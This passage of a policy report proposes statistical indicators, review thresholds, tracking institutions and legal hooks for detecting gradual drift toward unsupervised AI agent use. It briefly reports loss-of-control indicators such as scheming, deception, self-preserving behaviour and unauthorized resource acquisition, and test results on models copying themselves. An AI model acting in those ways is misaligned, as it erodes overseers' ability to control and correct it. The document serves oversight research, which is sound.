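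A company could make drift look smaller by choosing a favorable baseline date. For example, if the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code reached 50 minutes, it would be about 10% above its early January 2026 peak but double its level at the start of October 2025. Readers can judge the choice if the company publishes the earlier data and its reason for the date.

### Fixed and moving baselines

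A *control chart* helps to separate real changes from random variation. It plots an indicator week by week against its baseline, with a limit on either side. The limits usually lie three standard errors from the baseline, and the standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* sessions is:

**√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Suppose 25% of a product's sessions start without permission checks, as Anthropic found for interactive use of Claude Code, and the developer samples 10,000 sessions a week. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 10,000), or 0.43 percentage points. Limits set three standard errors (about 1.3 points) either side of 25% are 23.7% and 26.3%. If nothing changes, a weekly value will fall outside them about once in 370 weeks.

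Suppose the true share now rises by 0.05 points a week. One analyst keeps the original baseline, and another resets it to the current level every 13 weeks.

| After | True share | Rise above the fixed baseline | Rise above the moving baseline, just before its reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 25.65% | 0.65 points | 0.65 points |
| 26 weeks | 26.3% | 1.3 points | 0.65 points |
| 52 weeks | 27.6% | 2.6 points | 0.65 points |
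| 104 weeks | 30.2% | 5.2 points | 0.65 points |

The share reaches the limit after half a year and is far above it after two years with the fixed baseline, but never gets more than halfway to the limit with the moving baseline. Random variation would still push a week over the limit in about one calendar quarter out of four, but the analyst would find a rise of at most 0.65 points, and the next week's value would almost always be back within the limit.

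A larger sample would make a rise of 0.65 points easy to detect, but each quarter someone would still reasonably decide that it was too small to matter. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes the same danger for society as a whole, where each decision to delegate something to AI may make sense, but millions of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

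Moving baselines are still useful for spotting sudden jumps because they show what changed since the last release. The developer can plot both, but the fixed one should determine when to hold a review. Hospitals that use control charts also have to decide when to recalculate their limits, and NHS England (2019) gives them guidance on this. For an AI product, there are two good reasons to move a fixed baseline: a documented review has accepted the new level, or the measurement itself has changed, for example because of a new labeling model. In the second case, the developer should correct the baseline but keep its original date.

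### Baselines for separate groups

Medicine offers a model for using a fixed baseline while monitoring groups separately. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) tracked how many newborns had a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. They used baseline rates from 2001 to 2004 to monitor deliveries in 2005, and followed first-time mothers separately from women who had given birth before.

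New and established users also need separate baselines, preferably by sign-up month, so that a change in the mix of users doesn't hide a rise in an indicator or look like one. New users have no history, but the developer can compare their first month with the first month of people who joined earlier. Business customers and scripted runs also need their own baselines.

Dividing the sample into more groups leaves fewer sessions in each. If the 10,000 weekly sessions came from four equal groups, each would contribute 2,500, and the limits for each group would widen from 1.3 points to 2.6. To keep the original precision, the developer would have to sample 10,000 sessions from each group.

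### How large a change matters

A developer doesn't have to sample, because its telemetry may cover millions of sessions. With a million sessions a week, three standard errors shrink to 0.13 percentage points, so a rise from 25% to 25.2% would trigger an alarm.

Limits this tight also set off alarms for ordinary ups and downs. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* shows this with 20 weeks of data from emergency departments in England's National Health Service, which received about 280,000 patients a week. The departments saw an average of 95.3% of patients within four hours. The usual formula puts the limits about 0.12 percentage points either side of that average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, though nothing unusual seems to have happened.

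The formula fails because it allows only for sampling error, while real weeks also differ in weather, staffing and much else. The statistician David Laney proposed a correction in 2002:

1. Express each week's value as a number of standard errors above or below the average.
2. Calculate the average jump from one week to the next.
3. Divide that by 1.128, the average jump that chance alone would produce.
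4. Multiply the original limits by the result.

For the hospital data, the correction widens the limits to about 1.3 points, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. The correction suits tracking drift because it relies on jumps between neighboring weeks. A creep of 0.05 points a week adds almost nothing to those jumps, so it barely widens the limits meant to catch it.

A real change may still be harmless, so the review threshold has to depend on the change's consequences. Suppose a product has a million sessions a week, and one session in a thousand includes a dangerous command. If the share of sessions that run without permission checks rises by one percentage point, 10,000 more sessions a week run unchecked, with about 10 dangerous commands among them. At its 89% block rate, Anthropic's machine check would have stopped about 9 of those. A developer willing to accept at most 18 extra dangerous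 commands a week without a review should therefore set the threshold at 2 points.

By this measure, the creeping share in the earlier example adds about 46 dangerous commands a week after two years. Someone who reset the baseline every quarter would never have seen more than 6 extra a week. The rate of one in a thousand is invented here, and a real developer would have to estimate it from incidents and flagged sessions. Even a rough estimate is better than a statistical limit, which shrinks as the product grows and doesn't measure harm.

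A fixed percentage increase cannot replace this calculation. Sibanda and Sibanda designed one of their charts to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. That threshold suits rare events, but a share that starts at 25% would have to reach 33% to meet it, which would take more than three years at 0.05 percentage points a week.

### Cumulative-sum charts for slow change

A control chart judges each week separately, so it ignores a long series of values that all lie slightly above the baseline. The standard tool for this is the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM. According to Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, its main use is to detect a gradual shift or trend. Each week, the analyst updates a running sum:

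**new sum = old sum + this week's rise above the baseline − allowance**

The sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The allowance is a small rise that the analyst is prepared to ignore, so random variation around the baseline tends to cancel out while a lasting rise accumulates. An alarm goes off when the sum passes a limit set in advance.

With an allowance of 0.2 points and a limit of 2, the creeping share produces these values, leaving random variation aside:

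| Week | Rise above the fixed baseline | Added that week | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 2.25 |

The alarm comes in week 13, but the share doesn't reach the control chart's limit until week 26. With 10,000 sessions a week, sampling error alone would cause a false alarm about once every nine years.

A lower limit detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains for the monitoring of surgeons. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1 would catch the creep in week 10, three weeks sooner, but would cause a false alarm about once a year.

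### Thresholds already in use

Several existing rules reduce an agent's autonomy or call for a new assessment, but most are triggered by something other than gradual changes in use.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a numerical threshold, returning to human approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The rule takes effect immediately, without a meeting, but it applies to one session at a time. It would miss a gradual shift toward riskier work across all users if each session had only two blocked actions.

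The limit of 20 blocks also becomes stricter as sessions grow longer. If the machine check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as in Anthropic's earlier test, a session of 5,000 harmless actions would reach the limit through mistakes alone. Very long runs would then bring a person back in, which may be useful but could also push users to switch the checks off.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a similar rule for companies that deploy agents. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, these systems start with mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when they detect a security event.

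The financial-services profile from Hsu and colleagues comes closer to a trigger for drift, because reflexive approval alone can move an agent up a tier. Each profile also expires after a set period, or sooner if the institution makes a significant change, such as giving the agent a more consequential kind of action or removing a critical control. They also suggest a stricter option, in which a profile lapses after a fixed number of days unless someone confirms it with fresh information. That would force periodic review even when no single change was large enough to void the profile.

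They also grade the evidence on three levels. A bank compiles a profile from its own documents and settings at the first level, tests the agent at the second, and has a qualified outsider test it at the third. A profile's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any of its four parts: autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls. A bank with excellent tests of its controls but only a written assurance that people review approvals would therefore stay at the first level.

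Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose warning levels from 0 to 5 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They use "indicator" for a type of behavior by an AI system, and list seven:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behavior
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a wrongly learned goal
- gradual drift in the model's behavior

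Level 1 means that such behavior has appeared only in research, level 3 means that several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed.

These levels would miss the drift described here. If a perfectly behaved model took over more and more unchecked work, the warning level would stay at 0 because there would be no incident. The levels also depend on words such as "sporadic" and "widespread", which two analysts could apply differently. Still, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and they cite a distinction between an AI system that undermines human control and people who stop exercising it. A usage indicator would cover the second case.

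In the Singapore report, Bengio and colleagues argue that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", with developers relaxing approval requirements based on data about how the agent has performed. They also cite Singapore's official framework for agents, which calls for human approval in situations involving high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, or limits that the user has set.

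This principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants more autonomy, but performance data can mislead when people check less of the work. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of tasks. If people carefully check 80% of the results, they will notice mistakes in 1.6% of tasks. If they later check only 30%, they will notice mistakes in 0.6%, and the agent will appear to have improved. A track record is therefore good evidence only if it comes from a random sample of finished work that someone checks equally thoroughly every time. The record also covers only the kinds of task people have already handed over, so it can't justify unattended work on much larger ones.

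Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards for dangerous models. The best-known triggers for these safeguards concern what a model can do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That addition also concerns what a model might do. According to Boudreaux, assessments of new models cover risks such as cyberattacks, but there has been no way to assess how deployment affects people's power to decide. Boudreaux's team is developing "agency audits" for each new model to assess this.

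A framework covers drift if it would require someone to act when the same model, with the same capabilities, runs unattended for twice as long as it did a year earlier. Only a trigger based on usage would do this. An audit at each model release would help, but it would miss a rise between releases. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could be a place to add a usage trigger, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to keep assessing risks after release.

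### A two-step scheme

A developer would probably do best to set two thresholds for each indicator. A small rise prompts one analyst to spend about a day checking whether the change is real. A larger rise requires a documented review of whether anyone intended it and whether it is acceptable.

Both thresholds should be tighter for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's harm scale, which runs from 0 to 10, could help sort these actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking its entire source code scores 10. Hsu and colleagues rank 12 classes of action by how reversible they are, from reading records to moving money and granting access. The values below are a starting point, and each developer should replace them with its own estimate of consequences.

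| Indicator | Prompts a look | Requires a documented review |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that start without permission checks | Cumulative sum passes its limit | Rise of 2 points |
| Easily undone actions without human approval, such as edits to project files | Rise of 5 points | Rise of 10 points |
| Hard-to-undo actions without human approval, such as emails to customers | Rise of 2 points | Rise of 4 points |
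| Irreversible actions without human approval, such as payments | Cumulative sum passes its limit | Rise of 1 point, or any release that removes approval by default |

All rises are measured from the fixed baseline. In the creeping example, the developer would take a look in week 13, when the share had risen by 0.65 points, and would have to complete a review once the rise reached 2 points in week 40. That leaves about half a year between the two to find the cause. A yearly review of every indicator would catch any rise that stayed just below its threshold.

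Checking alarms in two steps also limits the time spent on false ones. A dozen indicators for each of six user groups make 72 charts. If each gives a false alarm once in 370 weeks, the developer will get about ten a year. A one-day first look at each would take two working weeks in total. If every alarm led straight to a week-long review by five people, the reviews would take 50 working weeks, about one person's full-time job. If the limits were uncorrected and 16 out of 20 values fell outside them, as in the hospital data, the 72 charts would produce more than 50 alarms a week. Analysts who investigate one false alarm after another may also stop taking alarms seriously, much as Claude Code's testers did with permission prompts.

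The analyst who maintains the indicators can do the initial check, looking at whether the logging or the labeling model changed, whether the mix of users shifted, and whether a planned rollout was under way. A documented review needs a named person with the authority to change the product's defaults, just as a named owner signs each of Hsu and colleagues' profiles. At least one other participant should have no stake in the product's growth.

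The developer should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a review request within, say, 30 days. Silence shouldn't count as acceptance, but automatically restoring the old settings could do harm if it replaced a good machine check with inattentive human approval. It would be safer to block further loosening of permissions until the review is complete.

Reviewers may conclude that the rise was a measurement error, or that it is fine as it stands, for example because the extra unattended work is easy to undo and a random sample shows no increase in serious mistakes. They may accept the rise for some users or actions and require approval again for others, or accept it on condition that the developer adds a safeguard such as a machine check or a reliable way to undo changes. They may also reverse the rise. In each case, the record should include the size of the rise, the evidence,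 the decision and the name of the person who made it.

If reviewers accept a rise in an indicator, the developer can move the working baseline to the new level so the same alarm doesn't keep going off, but the original baseline should stay on the chart. If reviewers accept three 2-point rises in a row, each may be reasonable, but at the third review they should judge the full 6-point rise, including whether the first reviewers would have accepted that much at once.

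## Who could track the indicators

A review threshold is useful only if someone measures the same indicator in the same way for years. Developers, companies that use other companies' models in their agents, public bodies, visiting evaluators and independent indexes could all do this. They differ in what they can see, whether they can keep measuring for that long, how independent they are and how much they have published.

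### Developers

A developer can follow its own product closely. Anthropic can trace a Claude Code session from beginning to end, which is how it measured turns, interruptions and auto-approval. It knows much less about the agents that other companies build on its models. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic could not reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same session, so it analyzed 998,481 tool calls individually and could not measure how long those agents ran.

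Counting individual calls also gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. If coding agents made 100 calls per job and all other agents made 10, coding would account for only about one job in 11.

The data excludes some activity, such as any review that customers do in their own systems. Anthropic also cannot always tell real actions from tests. For example, one group of calls, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, and the company does not know whether any of the trades went through.

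To protect privacy, the analysis also leaves out any group of similar calls that comes from too few customers. A risky new use of agents would therefore stay hidden until enough customers had adopted it. If a customer switched its agent from Claude to a competitor's model, the activity would disappear from Anthropic's figures even though the agent kept working as before.

Developers also decide which measurements to repeat. Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend its analysis over time. Its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions built on that work but introduced a new framework, based on who makes the decisions in a session. The results are useful, but they don't continue the earlier charts of turn length and auto-approval.

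The developers' main weakness is their lack of independence. When OpenAI published its Codex research in June, The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* pointed out that every number came from the company that sells the product, which was then considering a stock market listing. The paper, by Johnston and colleagues, discloses that two of its six authors are academics who worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. The Next Web also objected that the paper ignores whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. That objection is only partly fair, since the paper does describe the unlimited use and training that staff get.

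A company that sells agents has a commercial reason to publish figures showing that people delegate more, but less reason to report that they check less. Anthropic did publish an experiment showing how little paid testers check, but it did so when announcing a new default that the results supported. If a developer publishes nothing about an indicator, outsiders should not assume that it has stayed the same.

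### Companies that use other companies' models

Most agents combine a model from one company with software from another. Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, to show how this divides knowledge of the agent. HubSpot's Breeze Agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the software that directs them, and its business customers configure and deploy the agents. OpenAI can't see how the customers configured the agents, HubSpot sees only part of what happens after deployment, and the customers can't inspect the model.

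HubSpot's Breeze requires human approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot is better placed than OpenAI to count how many of its customers' agents run this way, but only the customer knows whether an employee looks at the results the next morning.

Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which sell access to many companies' models, can keep following an agent when its owner switches from one developer's model to another's. No single developer can do this. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic in which programming accounted for 58% of tokens. But a marketplace has data only on its own customers, and it can't tell whether anyone is supervising the agent.

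Companies in this group have information that nobody else has, but they have published little that could be tracked over time. Perplexity's comparison of its search and agent products is one exception. Thousands of companies would also have to agree on definitions before anyone could add up their figures. Builders have the same commercial interest as developers. Companies that only buy agents have less reason to exaggerate their use, but they may not want to admit that nobody checks the agents.

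### Public bodies and visiting evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has come closest to publishing a regular series of data on agents in use. It produced Stein's count of agent tools, described earlier, which Stein also presents in a dashboard of monthly installs from November 2024 to February 2026. The project is a collaboration with the Bank of England, which has an interest in agents that can move money. The Institute can repeat the count each month without any company's permission.

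Even so, the series may not last. Stein warns that the method will stop working if agents build their own tools as they need them. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the share of new tool servers that showed signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. Most of these still appeared on public sites where the Institute could count them, but an agent that writes a tool for one job has no reason to publish it. The categories are also becoming less informative now that action tools account for 65% of downloads. Stein suggests dividing action tools further, for example by how reversible their actions are. That would help, but the old and new categories would have to run side by side for a while to keep the trend.

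The Institute's web summary puts the starting share of action tools at 24%, while the paper puts it at 27%. That three-point difference matters little when the share rises to 65%, but it would matter in a year when the share moved by only a few points.

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines evidence of what models can do with evidence of how people use them. It found that models' success rate on tests of whether they could copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

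The Institute is not a regulator, so it depends on companies' cooperation for anything they don't publish. Stein recommends using tool counts to spot new uses early, then using surveys, interviews and reviews of usage data to investigate them. Financial regulators could help with the later steps, since they can require information from the banks they supervise.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, has a similar limitation. It belongs to a standards agency that does not regulate companies. Its work on AI agents includes a January 2025 method for testing how easily an attacker can hijack one. Such tests help developers before release, but they do not measure how much people delegate to agents or check their work.

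The EU AI Office has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request information from developers of general-purpose models to assess whether they comply with the law. It can also supervise products whose model and software come from the same company, which would cover Claude Code and Codex. These powers exist to enforce legal duties, so whether the office could use them to collect a yearly series depends on what those duties include.

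The OECD already collects answers to a common set of questions. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) summarizes reports from 31 organizations under a framework that grew out of a G7 code of conduct. Of these, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 describe specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight assess the whole system, including the tools, data and other software the agent can reach. The organizations report on themselves, and the published findings concern their controls rather than how people use their agents. But the OECD could also ask them for a few usage figures.

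Visiting evaluators can see inside a company for a short time. In 2026, for example, researchers from METR and Redwood Research had three weeks of deep access at OpenAI to test how it monitors its internal agents. Evaluators can use such a visit to check whether a company's figures are right, but they measure the indicators only once, and the company decides whether to invite them back.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

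University researchers run the AI Agent Index, which covers more companies than any developer can. Staufer and colleagues compiled the 2025 edition, which describes 30 agents as of December 31, 2025.

Products were chosen from 95 candidates, found with AI research tools, using three sets of criteria. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on its environment and handle varied tasks. It also needed either a large audience or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several industry and transparency groups. It had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms that businesses use to build agents.

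Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total. Each person handled the same fields for every agent, which kept judgments consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers discussed and settled 37 disagreements, and used an AI model to look for remaining errors. They used only public information, such as documentation, demonstrations and what they could see in the products' interfaces. They did not test how any agent behaved.

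The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of the gaps were in the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty, compared with 92 of 1,110 (8%) in the other fields. Business platforms lacked 66% of their safety entries, browser agents 60% and chat products 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

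An empty field means only that the team found no public information. A company could fill gaps by publishing a help page, without changing its product. The number of empty fields measures documentation, so it would be a poor indicator of autonomy.

The Index is more useful for comparing types of product. Staufer and colleagues rated each agent on the five-level scale described earlier, where the user is an operator at level 1 and an observer at level 5.

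| Product type | Usual levels | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 1–3 | Sends a message, then waits while the agent carries out one set of actions |
| Browser agents | 4–5 | Gives the task and has little chance to step in before the agent finishes |
| Business platforms, during setup | 1–2 | Chooses the triggers, actions and limits |
| Business platforms, once running | 3–5 | Often nothing, because an event such as a new email starts the agent |

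Many products cover a range of levels. ChatGPT answers ordinary questions at level 1 but can conduct research at levels 3 to 5. Claude Code, which the Index groups with the chat products, ranges from 1 to 4. These ranges show what a product allows but not how often people use it at each level.

For that reason, the rating would probably not have reflected the largest change in Claude Code's defaults in 2026. The 2025 entry sets the upper end at level 4 because users could switch on auto-approval. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, the product could still operate at any level from 1 to 4, so the rating could have stayed the same. The separate field for approval requirements would have changed, because it records that Claude Code needs permission to run commands and edit files. That field is therefore more useful than the autonomy level for tracking drift.

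Outsiders can read the harness code of 7 of the 30 agents in the Index, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They could not use Cihon and colleagues' method, which scores an agent's autonomy from its code, on the other 23.

### Why the Index has no trend line

The first edition of the index can't serve as a baseline for the second. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) described 67 systems as of the end of 2024, with 33 fields for each, but no field for autonomy level. It also included many research projects and specialized coding agents, which the second edition's criteria excluded.

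The questions changed as well. Four of the 45 fields in the 2025 edition record why a product qualified. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 16 of the other 41 are new, 16 are reworked versions of earlier fields, and 9 are unchanged. The team also dropped eight fields. The 2024 edition had a field for notable observations about usage, but the closest field in 2025 mostly records what activity data the product shows its users.

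Disclosure of safety policies shows how misleading a comparison between the two editions could be. In 2024, 13 of 67 systems (19%) had a published safety policy, and in 2025, 15 of 30 (50%) referred to a safety framework. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more open, because Casper and colleagues counted 18 academic projects among their 67 systems, while the later criteria favored large companies, which are more likely to have such policies. Leaving out the academic projects would raise the 2024 share to 27% at most. The rest of the difference could come from new policies, the choice of larger companies or the reworded question, and the two editions don't provide enough information to separate these causes.

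The share of systems with external safety testing appears flat, at 6 of 67 in 2024 and 3 of 30 in 2025. If large companies commission more tests than small ones, the share could look flat in a sample of larger companies even if it fell overall.

The front page of the AI Agent Index says that autonomy levels are rising as releases accelerate. But the team has rated autonomy levels only once, so the Index can show at most that newer products have higher levels than older ones, not that any product's level has risen. The market as a whole could become more autonomous as new products are added, even if each product stayed as autonomous as it was at launch.

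The revisions probably improved the Index, since the 2025 edition examines fewer, more widely used products in more detail. But each revision also makes the new edition impossible to compare directly with earlier ones. In June 2026, the front page still presented the 2025 edition as current. If the team keeps its end-of-year cutoff, the next edition would describe products as of December 31, 2026. The Index would have its first two comparable data points if that edition kept the fields for autonomy level and approval requirements unchanged and covered the same 30 agents along with any new ones.

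Funding problems could also interrupt the series. A research training program called MATS paid stipends to two of the nine researchers who produced the 2025 edition. If an index depends on temporary funding, its researchers may struggle to use the same method for ten years.

### A division of labor

No single group combines a full view of the data with independence from the companies, but the work divides fairly naturally.

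| Tracker | What it can see | Could it keep a series going? | Independence | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own products in full, and single requests from other companies' agents | Yes, if it chooses to | Low | Calculate figures from its logs |
| Company using another's model | Settings, approvals and later review for its own agents | Yes, but definitions would vary between companies | Low for sellers, higher for buyers | Report approval settings that the model's developer can't see |
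| Public institute | Public traces, and whatever companies provide or the law requires | Probably, though a new government can change its mission | High | Set definitions and publish results |
| Visiting evaluator | Nearly everything for a few weeks | Only if invited back | Fairly high | Check developers' calculations |
| Independent index | Documentation, interfaces and test accounts | Only with lasting funding | High | Record default permissions |

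The smallest arrangement that could produce a comparable yearly series would need one public institute, one index team, one outside evaluator and the developers of about ten widely used agents:

1. The institute publishes a list of products and exact definitions of four figures. These are the share of tasks that people delegate, the median and 99.9th percentile number of actions in an unattended run, and the share of sessions that start with no human approval required.
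2. Each developer calculates the figures for the same four weeks every year. October would be a reasonable choice because it avoids the winter holidays.
3. The index team audits the default permissions of the same products. Making the eight test requests three times each, on a new account and an upgraded one, would take 48 requests per product and 480 in all.
4. The evaluator picks two developers at random each year, after all the figures are in, and recalculates theirs from the original logs.
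5. The institute publishes everything in one table and marks any figure that a developer did not supply.

Developers would still need the fuller set of measurements described earlier for their own reviews. The catch rate for planted actions would be the best addition to the shared table, once the companies agreed on a common set of test items.

With two checks a year among ten developers, each developer would have about a two-in-three chance of being checked at least once in five years. That should discourage careless or selective reporting, and it would cost much less than checking every developer every year.

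The institute would also need a rule for new products, so that their arrival doesn't change the overall figures just by changing the mix of products. The table should show the change for products that appear in both years and list newcomers separately. If a definition has to change, the developers should calculate that year's figures under both the old and new definitions.

The UK AI Security Institute could plausibly track the indicators because it already monitors agent tools and can analyze usage data. The OECD has less of this technical experience, but companies in many countries already report to it. Either could start with the developers that agree to take part.

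This arrangement would still miss agents that other companies build on the same models. The easiest way to begin covering them would be to ask each large platform to report once a year what share of its customers' active agents run without an approval step. HubSpot and similar companies could probably calculate this from customers' settings without reading any of the customers' data.

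## Making disclosure routine

A yearly table of comparable figures would require developers to calculate the same things every year. At present, they choose what to publish and when. Much of the raw material already exists. Developers release a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and risks, with most major models. The schedule is predictable, but the cards mostly cover testing from before the release. Changelogs date every version of a product but contain no usage figures. Research posts such as Anthropic's February 2026 study do contain usage figures, but only for the months studied. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closest to a regular series, although the company has changed its labeling model and sampling method.

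Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats for documenting AI systems, including model cards, audit cards and usage cards. They consider none comparable to their own agent cards. More than half of the safety fields on the agent cards had gaps because developers had published nothing on those topics.

To turn this material into a series, developers would have to keep their definitions fixed, publish on dates set in advance and tie each figure to a release. OpenAI's agent runtime figures meet none of these conditions. Those for June and September 2026 cover different staff in different units. Anthropic points out that its autonomy data exist only because it chose to build the infrastructure to collect them. Other developers need not do the same unless a law requires it.

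### What the law requires now

None of the main AI laws in the EU and the United States requires a developer to publish how autonomously people use its product.

| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Main duty | Does it reach the indicators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Applies on paper since August 2026 | Monitor high-risk systems in use | Perhaps, but only in the company's files |
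| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In use, voluntary | Report on the risks of the most powerful models | Only if the developer includes them |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish safety frameworks and model reports, and report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's | No, though the state could add them |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigating Anthropic and OpenAI | Answer the commission's demands | Only if the commission asks |

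The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. A coding agent or personal assistant would usually not be covered. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the oversight rule, which governs how systems are designed. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A company could meet these requirements without counting how often anyone steps in.

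The bias provision is also hard to enforce, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, which argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that supply systems and does too little about design and context as causes of bias. Data on how often staff catch planted errors would give an enforcer firmer evidence than a training manual that warns them about bias.

Article 72 comes closer to the indicators. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces the text, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether the systems still comply. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives the purpose as learning from use and correcting problems in time. Compliance includes the oversight rule, so if the staff who supervise a hiring agent approve every rejection within a second, its supplier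 has reason to doubt that the oversight still works. The number of approvals and the time they take would be relevant data. But the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which companies keep for the authorities and don't have to publish.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2, 2026 as the date Article 72 starts to apply. However, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that amended the Act, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Before December 2027, Article 72 has practically nothing to apply to.

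Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This is a serious gap for products that drift toward autonomy. A new default permission might count as a significant design change, but the design does not change when users stop reading prompts.

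The same law requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. Adding run length, approval rates and catch rates to that template would be the simplest way to bring the indicators into European law, but it would cover only high-risk systems.

When the EU AI Office supervises a product such as Claude Code, it can request information in two ways. A company may decline a simple request, but if it answers, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading figures. The company must answer a formal decision. The office can also order a company to keep data it might otherwise delete. For either kind of request, the office has to state a legal basis and a purpose, and it may use what it learns only to apply the Act. A yearly simple request for a few usage figures would take little effort, but the office would first have to connect it to one of the Act's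 duties.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, and its 2025 code of practice gives developers a way to show that they follow them. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases update the report on their most capable model at least every six months. The code lists the level of human oversight among the sources of risk they should consider, so a developer could include usage figures, and the office could track them from one report to the next. But the code doesn't specify any such figures, and the full reports go to the office, not the public.

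The closest US laws are in New York and California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March, as closely tracking California's SB 53. According to Davis Polk, both laws require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

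New York also requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer could comply without publishing any usage figures. A change to the product around the model probably wouldn't trigger a report, so Anthropic could have made auto mode the default in Claude Code without filing one.

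The state office that will administer the New York law could ask large developers for a few autonomy figures without new legislation, since it may consider further reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. The figures are relevant because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", and the indicators measure how much oversight there is. A developer might argue, though, that ordinary office work has nothing to do with catastrophe.

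The FTC has the broadest power. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas are part of an investigation of possible harm to consumers, and companies' answers in such investigations generally stay confidential. But section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the commission to order companies to file annual reports, even when it suspects no violation. In 2025 it used this section to question seven companies about companion chatbots. It could use the same section to order yearly figures on agent use, if a majority of commissioners agreed.

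### Incidents and trends

Most existing disclosure duties apply only after an incident. New York law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California law within 15 days. If the share of unattended sessions doubled over two years but nobody died or lost control of a model, these rules would not require the developer to report the change.

Incident counts are also hard for the regulator to interpret without the number of unattended runs each year. Suppose an agent causes 10 serious incidents one year and 20 the next. If its unattended runs rose from 1 million to 4 million, the rate fell from 10 incidents per million runs to 5. If the number of runs stayed the same, the rate doubled.

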